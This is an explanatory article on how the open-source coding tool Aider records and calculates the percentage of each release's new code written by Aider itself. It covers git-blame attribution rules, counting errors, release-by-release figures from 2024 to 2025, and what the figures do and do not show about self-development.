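# Aider's record of how much of its own code it writes

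## What Aider is and how its edits are recorded

Aider is an open-source program for writing and changing software with a language model, an AI system that generates text, including program code. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the models. Aider runs in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. Paul Gauthier released it in 2023. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and modify it. Gauthier was previously the founding chief technology officer of the search company Inktomi (Simon Willison, *Aider*, 2024).

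Aider is a harness, which is software that gives a language model files and instructions and applies the edits that come back. It has no model of its own. Version 0.29.0, from April 2024, added direct connections to Anthropic, Cohere, Google's Gemini and many other providers, according to Aider's *Releases*. Its page in the public catalogue of Python software, *AI Pair Programming in Your Terminal*, also mentions models that run on the user's own computer. So "Aider wrote this line" means that a model wrote the line, usually at a person's request, and Aider put it into the file.

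Gauthier uses Aider to write changes to Aider itself, a form of self-development. Since July 2024, most of the project's release notes have included a figure for how much of the new code Aider wrote. For example, the v0.86.0 notes in Aider's *Releases* end with "Aider wrote 88% of the code in this release." The figure comes from the project's change history, so it can only be as accurate as the marks that Aider leaves there.

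Git, a program most software projects use to track changes, holds that history. A git repository is a folder of files and a record of every saved change to them. Each saved set of changes is called a commit. Git stores each commit with a date, a message describing the change, and the names of the author, who wrote the code, and the committer, who put it into git. For most commits, these are the same person. Every commit also has an identifier, such as 0984dd9aae. A tag is a readable name for one commit, and Aider's releases have tags such as v0.86.0. Two tags can mark the start and end of a period in the history. For the period from v0.75.0 to v0.76.0, Aider's *Comparing changes* lists 80 files, with 5,314 lines added and 2,240 removed.

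The most important git command here is git blame, which prints a file and shows which commit last changed each line. If one commit mixes the work of two people, git blame cannot separate their contributions.

### From request to commit

A person starts Aider with the names of the files to change and types a request in ordinary language, such as a new feature, a bug fix or a test. Aider's *FAQ* advises against adding the whole project, because irrelevant files distract the model and raise the cost. Instead of the remaining files, Aider sends the model a repository map, a compact outline of the entire codebase adapted to the current conversation. Aider may leave the map out for weaker models, which sometimes try to edit the code in it.

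Willison tried Aider on the code of his blog, a repository of 156 files. Aider limited its map of the repository to 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that models process. When he asked about one file, Aider sent 3,884 tokens and received 248, which cost two cents. He didn't change any code, but the figures give an idea of how little of a project a model needs to see at one time.

When the model's reply shows that it needs a file it has not been given, Aider offers to add the file. If the person agrees, Aider discards the proposed edits and submits the original request again, because models often make up the contents of files they lack.

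The model writes its edit as text in its reply, and Aider applies it to the file. In Aider's "diff" format, the edit consists of a file name, a passage to find and a passage to replace it with. In the "whole" format, which suits weaker models, the reply contains the complete file.

Since v0.36.0, Aider has automatically run a linter after every edit. A linter checks source code for errors without running it. If it finds any, Aider sends the report to the model and requests a fix. Aider can also run the project's tests and ask the model to fix any failures. It also commits the result, using another, usually cheaper model (the "weak model" in its settings) to write the commit message from the changes and the conversation.

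In the spring of 2024, Aider ran the linter, had the model fix any errors and then made a single commit. Since v0.47.0 (31 July 2024), according to Aider's *Releases*, it has committed the edit before running the linter and asked the user before trying to fix any errors. One request can therefore produce several commits. This makes little difference to attribution (the marks in a commit that identify Aider's work) as long as the model makes the repairs. If the user declines the offer and fixes the error by hand, the user becomes the last to change those lines.

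Before Aider edits a file that has uncommitted changes, it commits those changes separately. For example, if a developer has altered ten lines by hand without committing them and asks Aider for a new function in the same file, Aider commits the ten lines first and then adds the function. Otherwise, a single commit would contain both. Aider's *Git integration* says this keeps the developer's edits separate from Aider's and prevents the developer from losing work if Aider's change turns out badly. The developer can type /undo to discard the last change and still have the ten lines.

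The precaution also makes the count more accurate. Without it, git blame would attribute every line of a mixed commit to Aider, including the developer's ten. Users can turn it off with --no-dirty-commits, and the resulting mixed commits inflate Aider's share. They can also stop Aider from committing its own edits with --no-auto-commits. If they then commit the model's code with ordinary git commands, the commit doesn't record Aider's involvement, and Aider's share is understated. Aider's documentation discourages both settings.

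### The session of 24 May 2024

On the morning of 24 May 2024, Gauthier was working on a script named blame.py to find which lines of a file came from Aider. The script already had one function, get_aider_commits, which picked out the project's commits whose messages began "aider:". He asked Aider to write another, mark_aider_lines, which would print a file and mark each line those commits had introduced.

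The commit Gauthier made at 8:25 that morning contains the full exchange, because Aider copied the recent conversation into its commit messages at the time. Aider cut the messages to a single line in v0.38.0, so later commits show what changed but not what the user asked for.

The model replaced the last few lines of the script with the new function, which works like this:

1. It builds the set of Aider's commits with get_aider_commits.
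2. It reads the file and, for each line, runs git blame on that line alone.
3. It takes the commit's identifier from the start of the output and looks for it in the set.
4. If the identifier is there, it prints the line with an asterisk in front. Otherwise it prints two spaces and the line.

The model also added something that Gauthier had not requested, a check that whoever runs the script has supplied a file name.

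Aider applied the edit and ran flake8, a Python linter, with ten error codes switched on, covering faults such as broken syntax and undefined names. Flake8 reported two errors, both because get_aider_commits added identifiers to a list named "commits" that the function had never created. The function was older code that Gauthier's request had not mentioned and the model's first edit had not changed. Aider sent the model the linter's report, the lines around the errors, and the instruction "Fix any errors below, if possible." The model added a line that creates the empty list. Without that line, the script would have crashed as soon as it ran.

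Gauthier typed only one sentence in this exchange. Aider wrote the second request itself, and the resulting commit includes both the new function and the repair. The linter can detect an undefined name without running the code, but none of the ten error codes indicates whether `mark_aider_lines` marks the right lines.

So Aider wrote part of the script that counts Aider's work. This is less circular than it sounds. The function applies git blame and a fixed test of the commit message, and anyone can read it and run it on the public repository. A mistake in it would distort the count no matter who had made the mistake. (Run on its own source that morning, the script should have put an asterisk beside every line of mark_aider_lines.)

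The commit does not identify the model. OpenAI's GPT-4o is the most likely candidate because it had been Aider's default since 13 May, according to the notes for v0.35.0, but Gauthier could have chosen another.

### How Aider marks its commits

The only visible mark in the commit of 24 May is the prefix "aider:" at the start of the message. The author's name is just "Paul Gauthier". The prefix had been in use for at least six months, as it also began the message of the then most recent commit to versionbump.py, a release script in the same folder, on 17 November 2023.

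By 21 June 2024, Aider was appending "(aider)" to the author's name, the committer's name or both, according to that day's version of its documentation, *Git integration* (2024), so it started doing this in the four weeks after the blame.py session. For a developer named Jane Doe, the rule applies as follows.

| Who did what | Author name | Committer name |
|---|---|---|
| Jane writes and commits | Jane Doe | Jane Doe |
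| Jane writes, Aider commits | Jane Doe | Jane Doe (aider) |
| Aider writes and commits | Jane Doe (aider) | Jane Doe (aider) |

The middle row covers the ten hand-written lines. Aider made that commit but wrote none of its code, and only the author's name shows this. Counting every commit with "(aider)" in any of its names would credit Aider with Jane's work.

The June documentation includes switches that turn the name changes off, but it has no entry for the old message prefix. The prefix later returned as an optional feature. According to Aider, version 0.49.0, released on 10 August 2024, had two options for adding it. --attribute-commit-message-author, which replaced an older --attribute-commit-message, adds "aider:" when Aider wrote the changes. --attribute-commit-message-committer adds it to all commits that Aider makes, whoever wrote the code. With that second option on, the prefix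 no longer distinguishes Aider's code from a person's, and the May 2024 version of blame.py would have miscounted. The current documentation still describes both options this way, and both are off by default.

In *Proposal* on GitHub, the website that hosts Aider's repository, ei-grad objected that changing the names was non-standard, that users did not expect it, and that it might break the verification of signed commits, which lets others check who made a commit. ei-grad suggested using a convention that git users already had for joint work. As GitHub's *Required co-author information* explains, a person can credit a collaborator with a line in the commit message that starts "Co-authored-by:" and gives a name and an e-mail address. ei-grad proposed giving the name as "aider" with the language model in brackets after it. The prefix and the changed names show that Aider made an edit, whereas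 the co-author line also records which model Aider was using.

Aider adopted the idea in two steps. According to Aider, version 0.83.0 added the option --attribute-co-authored-by, which Andrew Grigorev contributed, and version 0.85.0 made the co-author line the default. A dated copy of the change log, Aider (2025), gives the release dates as 9 May and 27 June 2025.

Aider's current git documentation is slightly out of date. It still describes the co-author line as something a user can add, and the changed names as the default. The release note for v0.85.0 is explicit about the new default and has a date, so it is the better guide to what the program does. The documentation is more useful on how the two interact. The co-author line turns off "(aider)" in both names unless the user has explicitly asked to keep it.

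Evidence from outside the project fits that rule. Amplifying (2026), a site that tracks the output of AI coding tools on GitHub, adds up two forms of attribution for Aider and finds almost no overlap between them. It estimates 613,000 public commits for Aider in data through October 2026.

Under the default settings since June 2025, a commit with Aider's code has an ordinary author name, no prefix, and a co-author line in its message. The May 2024 version of blame.py looked only for messages that began with "aider:", so it would not recognise any of these commits.

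## How the share of a release is calculated

Aider's share is the percentage of the new source-code lines in a release that come from Aider's commits:

Aider's share = (Aider's new lines ÷ all new lines) × 100

The script that does the counting is blame.py. In May 2024 it could only mark Aider's lines in a single file. It has since grown to 9.8 KB, according to Aider's list of its scripts, and it now covers whole releases. Aider's *FAQ* describes the method in one sentence, as "something like git blame" followed by a count of who wrote the new lines. Together with the way git blame handles a period of history, that comes to six steps:

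1. Take the tags of two successive releases, such as v0.43.0 and v0.44.0.
2. List the source files in the newer release.
3. Run git blame on each file, limited to the commits between the two tags.
4. Discard every line that has not changed since the older tag.
5. Look up the commit that last changed each remaining line. If the commit has Aider's attribution, credit the line to Aider. Otherwise, credit it to the commit's author.
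6. Divide Aider's lines by the total and multiply by 100.

According to Git's manual, when git blame is given a starting point, it assigns every line that has not changed since then to the commit at the boundary, and it can mark that commit with a caret (^). This makes the fourth step possible, because a script can skip those lines and keep the rest.

A "new" line is any line that has changed since the last release. If someone changes one word of a line from 2023 in July 2024, the whole line counts as new in the July release. If three people change the same line between two releases, only the last of them gets credit. The script counts only the text that exists on the day of the release, so work deleted or overwritten before then has no effect.

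### The one release with published counts

Version 0.44.0 came out on 16 July 2024, nine days after v0.43.0. Its notes in Aider's *Releases* give the line counts used to calculate the percentage. Aider wrote 157 of 547 lines.

157 ÷ 547 × 100 = 28.7, which rounds to 29%

The other 390 lines were credited to people. In a release this small, one percentage point is between five and six lines, and any count of Aider's lines from 156 to 161 would also have rounded to 29%.

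Two days later, the notes for v0.45.0 gave only a percentage, which makes it hard to calculate Aider's share across several releases. Suppose Aider wrote 90% of a release with 100 new lines and 30% of a release with 900. The average of the two percentages is 60%, but Aider wrote only 360 of the 1,000 lines, or 36%. Anyone who wants Aider's share for a whole year has to run the script over that year.

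### Which files count

According to the FAQ, only source code counts, which leaves out documentation and prompt files. Prompt files hold the instructions that Aider sends to the language model, such as "Act as an expert software developer." They are technically Python code, with names like wholefile_prompts.py, so the project had to exclude them deliberately. The FAQ gives no reason, but the files contain mostly English prose.

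The calculation leaves out documentation written by people as well as the release notes that Aider helps to draft. For these notes, another of the project's scripts runs Aider on the change log, with a log file for reference. In December 2025 that script used OpenAI's GPT-5.

The FAQ does not list which file types count as source code, and some files are hard to classify, such as the model settings file, which tells Aider how to work with each language model. In Aider's comparison of v0.85.6.dev, a development version from the summer of 2025, with the code of December 2025, the end of this file grows by 521 lines, almost as many as in the whole v0.44.0 release. Many of these lines are nearly identical blocks for GPT-5 and its variants, repeated for each company that offers them. If the settings count as source code, one repetitive request to Aider can affect the share as much as weeks of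 harder programming.

The same comparison includes long lists of the other software Aider needs. A program called uv generates these lists, so neither a person nor a language model wrote them. They are plain text files, and the FAQ's wording suggests that they aren't counted.

The rule may also have changed over time. The title of a 20 March 2025 commit to Aider's scripts folder, "blame includes home page", suggests that blame.py began to count the project's home page. A home page would normally look more like documentation than source code, but it can contain a good deal of program code, so there is a case for including it. Releases before and after that date may therefore follow slightly different rules. The title doesn't show how many lines were added or who wrote them, so the effect on later percentages is unknown.

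### Moved and copied lines

Programmers often move code without rewriting it, for example when they split a long file in two. Git blame automatically follows renamed files, but by default it doesn't fully track smaller moves. In an example from Git's manual, a commit swaps two blocks of code in a file. Git blame credits one block to its original commit and the other to the commit that swapped them, even though the swap added no new code.

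Three options reduce the problem:

| Option | Effect |
|---|---|
| -M | Finds lines that moved within a file, if the block has at least 20 letters and digits |
| -C | Also finds lines from other files in the same commit, with a minimum of 40 letters and digits |
| -w | Ignores changes in spacing |

Using -C three times extends the search to files in any commit. This takes longer, but a block that someone copied from an old file keeps its original author.

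The FAQ doesn't mention whether blame.py uses any of these options, which can affect Aider's share of releases in which Gauthier reorganised the code. If he asks Aider to move 400 old lines into a new file, git blame without -C credits Aider with 400 new lines. With -C, it traces most of them to their original commits, which predate the older tag, so those lines aren't counted.

### How the script recognises Aider's commits

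The function get_commit_authors determines whether a commit counts as Aider's. It takes the author's name and adds "(aider)" if the commit message has a suitable mark. Some authors' names, such as "Jane Doe (aider)", already include it. The function does not use the committer's name, so lines that Jane wrote and Aider only committed still count as Jane's.

In v0.85.6.dev, the function only checks whether the first line of the commit message starts with "aider:". The December 2025 version also accepts "co-authored-by: aider" anywhere in the message. Both versions ignore case.

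In the summer of 2025, after v0.85.0 had made the co-author line the default, the counting script in v0.85.6.dev still could not recognise that line. With the default settings, it would have credited Aider's new commits to the person using Aider.

The project's front page at the time showed a share of 21% for v0.85.0. By December, with the corrected script in place, it showed 88% for v0.86.0. I think the 21% is likely an undercount, but the code doesn't prove it.

 

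Most of the commits in v0.85.0 may date from before the default changed, and outside contributors may have written much of the code by hand. Running the December script on v0.84.0 and v0.85.0 would settle the question. The project does not seem to have revised its published figures after the correction, since the December change log only adds new entries at the top.

### How the count goes wrong

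Git blame can credit the wrong author even when every commit is marked correctly. Suppose a release has 100 new lines, 60 written by Aider and 40 by Jane. Each row below starts with these lines and adds one event before the release. The examples assume that the script runs git blame without -w.

| Event | Aider's new lines | All new lines | Aider's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 100 | 60% |
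| Jane corrects one word in each of 10 Aider lines | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Aider indents 20 of Jane's new lines | 80 | 100 | 80% |
| Aider indents 100 lines from an older release | 160 | 200 | 80% |
| Jane deletes 30 of Aider's lines | 30 | 70 | 43% |
| A contributor adds 100 lines with another AI tool | 60 | 200 | 30% |

The calculation credits each line only to whoever changed it last. If Jane corrects one word in each of ten lines that Aider wrote, all ten lines count as hers. Aider likewise gets credit for any whole line of Jane's that it corrects.

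Changing indentation has a larger effect because it can make old code count as new. The -w option of git blame, which ignores whitespace, would prevent this, except when Aider splits one long line into two.

Deleted lines don't count toward the share. According to Git's manual, git blame reports nothing about lines that someone has deleted or replaced. If Jane fixes a bug by removing 200 lines and adding none, she gets no credit. If Aider writes 300 lines and Jane deletes 290 of them before the release, only the remaining ten count.

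The last row matters more as other AI tools spread. Anthropic's Claude Code also adds a co-author line to its commits, as ei-grad pointed out when proposing the same for Aider. But blame.py only looks for Aider's name, so it credits code from Claude Code to the person who committed it. If Aider's share is 60%, people may have typed much less than the remaining 40%.

Marking whole commits causes another error. Developers sometimes squash several commits into one before adding them to a project. If Aider made one of five commits and its co-author line ends up in the combined message, the December 2025 script credits Aider with all five.

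These errors can raise or lower the share, and their size depends on how people work. Polishing Aider's code by hand lowers the share, and asking Aider to tidy up old files raises it.

### Other tools' percentages

gptme, another open-source harness for the terminal, has a similar figure, which Aider's inspired. It was about 86% for January to May 2026, but it is a share of commits. A commit can contain one line or a thousand. If an AI makes nine one-line fixes and a person adds a feature of 91 lines in one commit, the AI's share is 90% of the commits and 9% of the lines.

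Windsurf, a code editor with built-in AI, has a measure called "% new code written by Windsurf". An editor can count code as it appears on the screen, whereas Aider's script counts what is left in git at the time of a release. The two counts can differ widely. The dashboards of two other products, Cursor and Claude Code, counted the lines those products had inserted. According to the developer of Git AI, a tool for tracking AI-written code, the totals were never close to the number of lines that GitHub showed for the same period.

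Git AI, which is now part of OpenAI, records whether an AI or a person wrote each line, instead of marking a whole commit. It saves this record when a developer commits, according to Git AI's *agent blame*. It stores the record in Git Notes, a git feature for attaching extra information to commits, and updates it when developers squash or merge their work. It also records the tool and the language model, so code from Claude Code would not be counted as human work.

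The AI's share depends on which lines are counted as its own. A sample in Git AI's README covers 104 added lines, 28 from a person and 76 from an AI, and lists 47 of the AI's lines as accepted. The AI's share is 73% if all its lines count and 45% if only the accepted ones do. The person presumably changed the other 29. If those changes were made in later commits, Aider's method would credit the changed lines to the person and produce the lower figure.

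Line-by-line records can still contain errors. In April 2026, Git AI (2026) fixed a bug that credited people with lines between an AI's edits, and another that lost records when developers resolved conflicting changes. It also removed its detection of copied lines, which had left gaps in the data.

gptme's 86% is a share of commits over five months, while the 88% for Aider v0.86.0 is a share of surviving lines in one release, so the two figures cannot be ranked. A fair comparison would need one script, with the same rules for files and attribution, run on both repositories over the same period.

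## What the release notes show, from July 2024 onward

The share of new code written by Aider first appeared in the release notes for v0.44.0, on 16 July 2024. The notes for v0.43.0 have no such line, and neither do the entries for v0.23.0 and v0.24.0 in Aider's *Release history*. Since v0.44.0, the notes for main releases (version numbers ending in .0) have usually included a figure, while those for small follow-up releases such as v0.85.5 have not.

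The table below covers all 43 main releases from v0.44.0 to v0.86.0. Most of the dates and figures come from Aider's dated change log and Aider's notes for the summer of 2024. Two releases have no figure, and their notes give no reason.

| Version | Date | Aider's share | Version | Date | Aider's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0.44.0 | 16 Jul 2024 | 29% | v0.66.0 | 1 Dec 2024 | 82% |
| v0.45.0 | 18 Jul 2024 | 42% | v0.67.0 | 6 Dec 2024 | none |
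| v0.46.0 | 29 Jul 2024 | 45% | v0.68.0 | 10 Dec 2024 | 71% |
| v0.47.0 | 31 Jul 2024 | 58% | v0.69.0 | 13 Dec 2024 | 68% |
| v0.48.0 | 6 Aug 2024 | 44% | v0.70.0 | 26 Dec 2024 | 74% |
| v0.49.0 | 10 Aug 2024 | 61% | v0.71.0 | 10 Jan 2025 | 60% |
| v0.50.0 | 13 Aug 2024 | 66% | v0.72.0 | 20 Jan 2025 | 52% |
| v0.51.0 | 20 Aug 2024 | 56% | v0.73.0 | 31 Jan 2025 | 69% |
| v0.52.0 | 23 Aug 2024 | 68% | v0.74.0 | 6 Feb 2025 | 77% |
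| v0.53.0 | Aug/Sep 2024 | 59% | v0.75.0 | 4 Mar 2025 | 46% |
| v0.54.0 | Aug/Sep 2024 | 64% | v0.76.0 | 10 Mar 2025 | 85% |
| v0.55.0 | Aug/Sep 2024 | 53% | v0.77.0 | 13 Mar 2025 | 72% |
| v0.56.0 | 9 Sep 2024 | 56% | v0.78.0 | 21 Mar 2025 | 92% |
| v0.57.0 | 21 Sep 2024 | 70% | v0.79.0 | 25 Mar 2025 | 65% |
| v0.58.0 | 29 Sep 2024 | 53% | v0.80.0 | 31 Mar 2025 | 87% |
| v0.59.0 | 4 Oct 2024 | 77% | v0.81.0 | 4 Apr 2025 | 86% |
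| v0.60.0 | 22 Oct 2024 | 49% | v0.82.0 | 14 Apr 2025 | 92% |
| v0.61.0 | 1 Nov 2024 | 68% | v0.83.0 | 9 May 2025 | 55% |
| v0.62.0 | 4 Nov 2024 | 84% | v0.84.0 | 30 May 2025 | none |
| v0.63.0 | 13 Nov 2024 | 55% | v0.85.0 | 27 Jun 2025 | 21% |
| v0.64.0 | 21 Nov 2024 | 74% | v0.86.0 | 9 Aug 2025 | 88% |
| v0.65.0 | 26 Nov 2024 | 81% | | | |

Sixteen of the 41 figures are 70% or higher, and seven are below 50%. The median is 66%.

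### The rise in 2024 and the swings of 2025

Grouping the releases by quarter makes the trend easier to see.

| Period | Releases with a figure | Lowest | Median | Highest | Releases at 70% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Sep 2024 | 15 | 29% | 56% | 70% | 1 |
| Oct–Dec 2024 | 11 | 49% | 74% | 84% | 7 |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | 10 | 46% | 70.5% | 92% | 5 |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | 4 | 21% | 70.5% | 92% | 2 |
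| Jul–Sep 2025 | 1 | 88% | 88% | 88% | 1 |

The lasting increase happened in 2024. After that, the median stayed slightly above 70%, while the gap between the highest and lowest figures widened.

Aider's share of the code can change a lot from one release to the next, so a single figure is poor evidence of a trend. The share was 84% in v0.62.0 and 55% in v0.63.0, released nine days later.

Aider's share was highest in the spring of 2025. Seven main releases came out between 10 March and 14 April, and its share was above 80% in five of them, with a peak of 92% in both v0.78.0 and v0.82.0. It then fell to 55% in v0.83.0 in May and 21% in v0.85.0 in late June. The figure for v0.84.0 is missing, so it is impossible to tell whether the share fell steadily or all at once. Six weeks after v0.85.0, it was back at 88%.

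### Why an average of the percentages misleads

The plain average of the 41 figures is 65%. This average ignores the size of each release, so Aider's share of all the new code over the whole period may not be 65%.

The releases seem to differ widely in size. v0.79.0 came out four days after v0.78.0 and lists five changes in its notes, while v0.85.0 came out four weeks after v0.84.0 and lists 25. v0.85.0 probably also had many more new lines, in which case its 21% should get much more weight than the 65% of v0.79.0. Only v0.44.0 has published line counts, so the correct weights are unknown. The medians also ignore release size, so they describe a typical release and don't give Aider's share of a quarter's code.

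### What could explain the changes

The notes give no reasons for high or low figures, so the explanations here are inferences from what changed and when.

Stronger language models are a reasonably good explanation for the rise in 2024. On 22 October 2024, v0.60.0 made a new version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet the default model. According to Aider's release notes, it was the best model so far on Aider's own code-editing benchmark. Aider's share of v0.60.0 was only 49%, but the new model can't have written much of that release if it became available just beforehand. Aider's median share was 56% in the five releases before v0.60.0 and 74% in the five after it.

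The share rose in a similar way in March 2025, after two releases that added new models. v0.75.0, which added basic support for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a share of 46%, and the next three releases had 85%, 72% and 92%. v0.79.0, which added Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had 65%, and the next three had 87%, 86% and 92%.

Models don't explain the drop in June, though. According to a table in Aider's FAQ in early August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for 67% of the tokens Gauthier had recently used to work on Aider. He had access to a model at least as good as those available in the spring.

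v0.58.0 introduced another candidate, a pairing of two models. A strong reasoning model, the "architect", works out how to solve the problem, and a cheaper and faster "editor" model turns the solution into edits to the files. The share was 70% in the release before it, 53% in v0.58.0 itself, and then 77% and 49%. That is too erratic to show an effect, and the new Claude Sonnet arrived three weeks later, which makes the two hard to separate. The notes also don't show how often Gauthier used the pairing on Aider's own code.

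The kind of work may matter more from one release to the next. A developer can often fix a small bug faster by typing the fix than by describing it to a model. Several releases full of fixes do have low shares. Aider wrote 53% of v0.55.0, whose notes mention many fixes for rare bugs that users had reported through a new crash-report feature, and 55% of v0.63.0, which was also largely fixes. But v0.74.0 also had many bug fixes, and Aider wrote 77% of it. A proper test would sort each release's commits by type and calculate Aider's share of each.

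### Outside contributors and the drop to 21%

Aider is mainly Gauthier's project, but Star History's *Aider-AI/aider* (2026), a page that tracks the repository's popularity, listed 180 contributors in April 2026. The release notes usually name the outside contributor responsible for a change, so counting the credited changes gives a rough idea of how much of a release came from other people.

| Version | Aider's share | Changes credited to outside contributors | All listed changes |
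|---|---|---|---|
| v0.63.0 | 55% | 0 | 7 |
| v0.78.0 | 92% | 5 | 15 |
| v0.79.0 | 65% | 0 | 5 |
| v0.82.0 | 92% | 1 | 13 |
| v0.83.0 | 55% | 8 | 32 |
| v0.85.0 | 21% | 14 | 25 |
| v0.86.0 | 88% | 4 | 10 |

v0.85.0 stands out. More than half of its listed changes came from outside contributors, and Aider's notes name 14 of them. (One further change is credited only to "contributor".) Across the other releases, however, the number of outside changes is a poor guide to the share. v0.78.0 had five and still reached 92%, while v0.63.0 had none and reached only 55%. In releases like v0.63.0, Gauthier presumably wrote most of the remaining code by hand.

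A count of changes also doesn't show their size, since one item in the notes can be a single corrected line or a large new feature. Two of the outside changes in v0.85.0 added MATLAB and Clojure to the repository map, which needs a file of search patterns for each programming language. Developers sometimes adapt these files from other projects. For example, a 60-line pattern file for Julia, added to Aider later in 2025, begins with a note naming the project it derives from. If the counting script includes such files, a contributor can get credit for many lines they didn't write. Outside contributors may also use Aider, and the script credits Aider with their lines if their commits have the right marks.

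The other likely cause of the 21% is the counting error described earlier, in which the script could not recognise Aider's new default mark. The timing of the recovery supports this explanation. The old script was still in place in v0.85.6.dev, which dates from 7 August 2025 or shortly after, and the figure was back up to 88% in v0.86.0 on 9 August. If Gauthier was using the default marks by then, someone must have corrected the script in between.

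Outside work and the counting error probably both contributed to the fall, but the published figures don't show how much each did. Outside work could have caused a real fall, which the counting error would have made look larger.

It is unclear which changes the 88% for v0.86.0 covers. The GitHub notes for that release list ten changes and cover everything since v0.85.0. The project's change log lists only one, wider support for OpenAI's GPT-5 models, because the follow-up releases to v0.85.0 have their own entries. If the script compared v0.86.0 with v0.85.5, the 88% describes a narrow piece of work. The GPT-5 variants that match this entry take up 32 of the repetitive blocks in the December 2025 settings file, or about 200 lines. If the script counts that file, those blocks could explain much of the recovery.

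### Whether changes in the counting rules raised the figures

Three known changes to the counting script came just before a jump in Aider's share:

- On 31 July 2024, the script began to count more types of file, according to Aider. The share rose from 45% in v0.46.0 to 58% in v0.47.0, released the same day.
- On 21 August 2024, the script stopped counting a file of prompts, according to Aider. The share rose from 56% in v0.51.0 to 68% in v0.52.0.
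- On 20 March 2025, the script began to include the home page, according to Aider. The share rose from 72% in v0.77.0 to 92% in v0.78.0.

Each time, the share fell again in the next release, to 44%, 59% and 65%, with no sign that the project had reversed the change. The new rules therefore can't explain the higher level of late 2024 and 2025 on their own, but they could still have raised individual figures. For instance, if Aider had just rewritten much of the home page, v0.78.0 would have gained many Aider lines that the old rule left out. Running one version of the script on all 43 releases would remove this uncertainty.

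### How the project presents the number

The project began publicising the figure two weeks after the first percentage appeared, when v0.47.0 added a graph of Aider's contribution to each release. A graph is a better summary than the latest figure alone because it shows how much the percentage varies between releases.

By March 2025, the project's front page on GitHub also showed the figure on a badge, next to badges for stars and downloads. The badge is labeled "Singularity", a word for a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow. Its hover text describes the number as the percentage of new code in the last release "written by Aider itself".

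The badge shows only the most recent figure, so it changed from 21% to 88% in August 2025 with no sign that either was unusual. To its credit, the project did display the 21%. Someone who saw the badge in July would have got a very different idea of how much of its own code Aider writes than someone who saw it in September.

Aider's FAQ says that Aider writes "usually about 70%" of the new code in each release. This is fair for the releases from October 2024 onward, which have a median of 73%, but a little high for the whole series, which has a median of 66%. The figures also vary more than "usually" suggests, with only 11 of the 41 falling between 65% and 75%.

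### Where the series stands in 2026

v0.86.0 is the latest release with a published share, and it was still the newest entry in the dated change log on 2 March 2026.

Two follow-up releases, v0.86.1 and v0.86.2, don't seem to have a published figure for the share of code Aider wrote, which is normal for follow-up releases. v0.86.1 was probably out by 23 August 2025, because a benchmark result from that day lists the next development version, 0.86.2.dev. The project's change log still had no entry for v0.86.1 four months later. In the autumn of 2026, the catalogue of Python software still listed v0.86.2 as Aider's current version.

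Work on Aider slowed after v0.86.0 but did not end. By December 2025, developers had added support for newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and repository maps for more programming languages. Star History recorded no commits pushed to GitHub in one week of April 2026. In May 2026, the FAQ's table of the models that Gauthier had recently used to write Aider totaled about 2.5 million tokens, with 42% from GPT-5.2 and 31% from GPT-5.4. The table also included GPT-5.5. Gauthier was still using Aider on its own code, with much newer models than in 2024, but the project had not published what share of the new code Aider wrote.

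## What the share says about tools that help build themselves

Aider's share is better evidence than most figures for AI-written code. The repository is public, so anyone can recount the lines. The program is widely used, and Amplifying estimates that it has more than 600,000 public commits. The count covers only released code, so demonstrations and abandoned experiments don't inflate it.

Even so, readers can take "Aider wrote 88% of the code in this release" to mean quite different things:

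- Aider wrote most of the new lines.
- Aider made its own development faster.
- Aider improves itself without a person.

Showing that Aider wrote most of the new lines requires a count that attributes them correctly, and the project has one. Of the 41 published figures, 34 are above 50%. The count has errors in both directions, but they would have to be large and mostly overstate Aider's share to reverse that result.

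To tell whether Aider speeds up its own development, someone would have to compare similar work done with and without it, and nobody seems to have done so. Release dates are a poor substitute because they evidently depend on other things too, such as how much time Gauthier has. Main releases came about every nine days from July 2024 to August 2025 and then stopped, although the available models kept improving.

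Nothing in Aider's published history looks like the program improving itself without a person. To do that, Aider would have to find a weakness in itself, choose a fix, test it and release it, and later versions would have to do this better than earlier ones.

### Which part of the loop Aider improves

When Aider edits its own code, it changes the harness that handles later requests. It might add an automatic check or a better way to apply edits, and later requests would benefit. This is a limited feedback loop. In the blame.py session, for instance, automatic linting caught a fault that would have crashed the script. If Aider wrote part of the linting code, it helped make its own later edits more reliable.

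The model is a separate product, and Aider's work doesn't retrain it. Some of Aider's public code may end up in a future model's training data, but only as one project among a great many.

The table of models in Aider's FAQ shows how separate the two parts are. In the copy from May 2026, OpenAI's models accounted for 85% of the tokens that Gauthier had recently used on Aider, and Google's for the other 15%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had fallen to 2%, from 67% the previous August. Most of the work had moved to different models in nine months, during which Aider had no main release. (The table counts tokens, which include text sent to the model, so it doesn't show how many lines each model wrote.)

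If Aider's share rises after a new model comes out, much of the credit may belong to the company that trained the model. To measure Aider's own contribution, someone could run the same model on the same tasks in an old and a new version of Aider. The tasks in Aider's code-editing benchmark would suit this test.

### What Gauthier still does

Gauthier decided that the project needed a script to count Aider's lines, and he typed the request that produced mark_aider_lines. He also chooses the model. Whoever starts Aider names the files to change, so they have to know roughly where the solution lies before the model starts.

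The maintainer also has to decide which bug reports deserve a fix, whether to accept other people's contributions, whether an edit is good enough to keep and when to publish a release. The repository doesn't record how closely he reads Aider's edits. Most of this work leaves no lines of source code, so the share doesn't measure it, and a release with a share of 100% could still depend on him for every decision.

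Aider can also run from a script with nobody at the keyboard, as it does when it drafts the release notes. But a person wrote that script and chose its task. Removing the person entirely would require another program to pick the tasks and judge the results.

### Why a high share need not mean a large speed-up

Suppose that writing code takes 30% of the time on a project and AI removes 88% of that. The other 70% stays the same.

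Speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.12) = 1 ÷ 0.736 = 1.36

Work goes about 1.36 times as fast, so a ten-week project takes a little over seven weeks. This illustrates Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get.

The 30% is an assumption. Dubach (2026), in a blog post on AI and productivity, puts writing code at 25–35% of software development, which would give a speed-up of 1.28 to 1.45. On a project with one main developer and few meetings, coding could take a larger share of the time.

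The calculation also treats 88% of the lines as 88% of the coding time. That is doubtful, because some lines take far more effort than others. It assumes as well that writing requests and checking the replies take no time, and that AI doesn't affect the rest of the work. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers:

| Assumption | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Coding takes 30% of the time and AI removes 88% of it | 1.36 |
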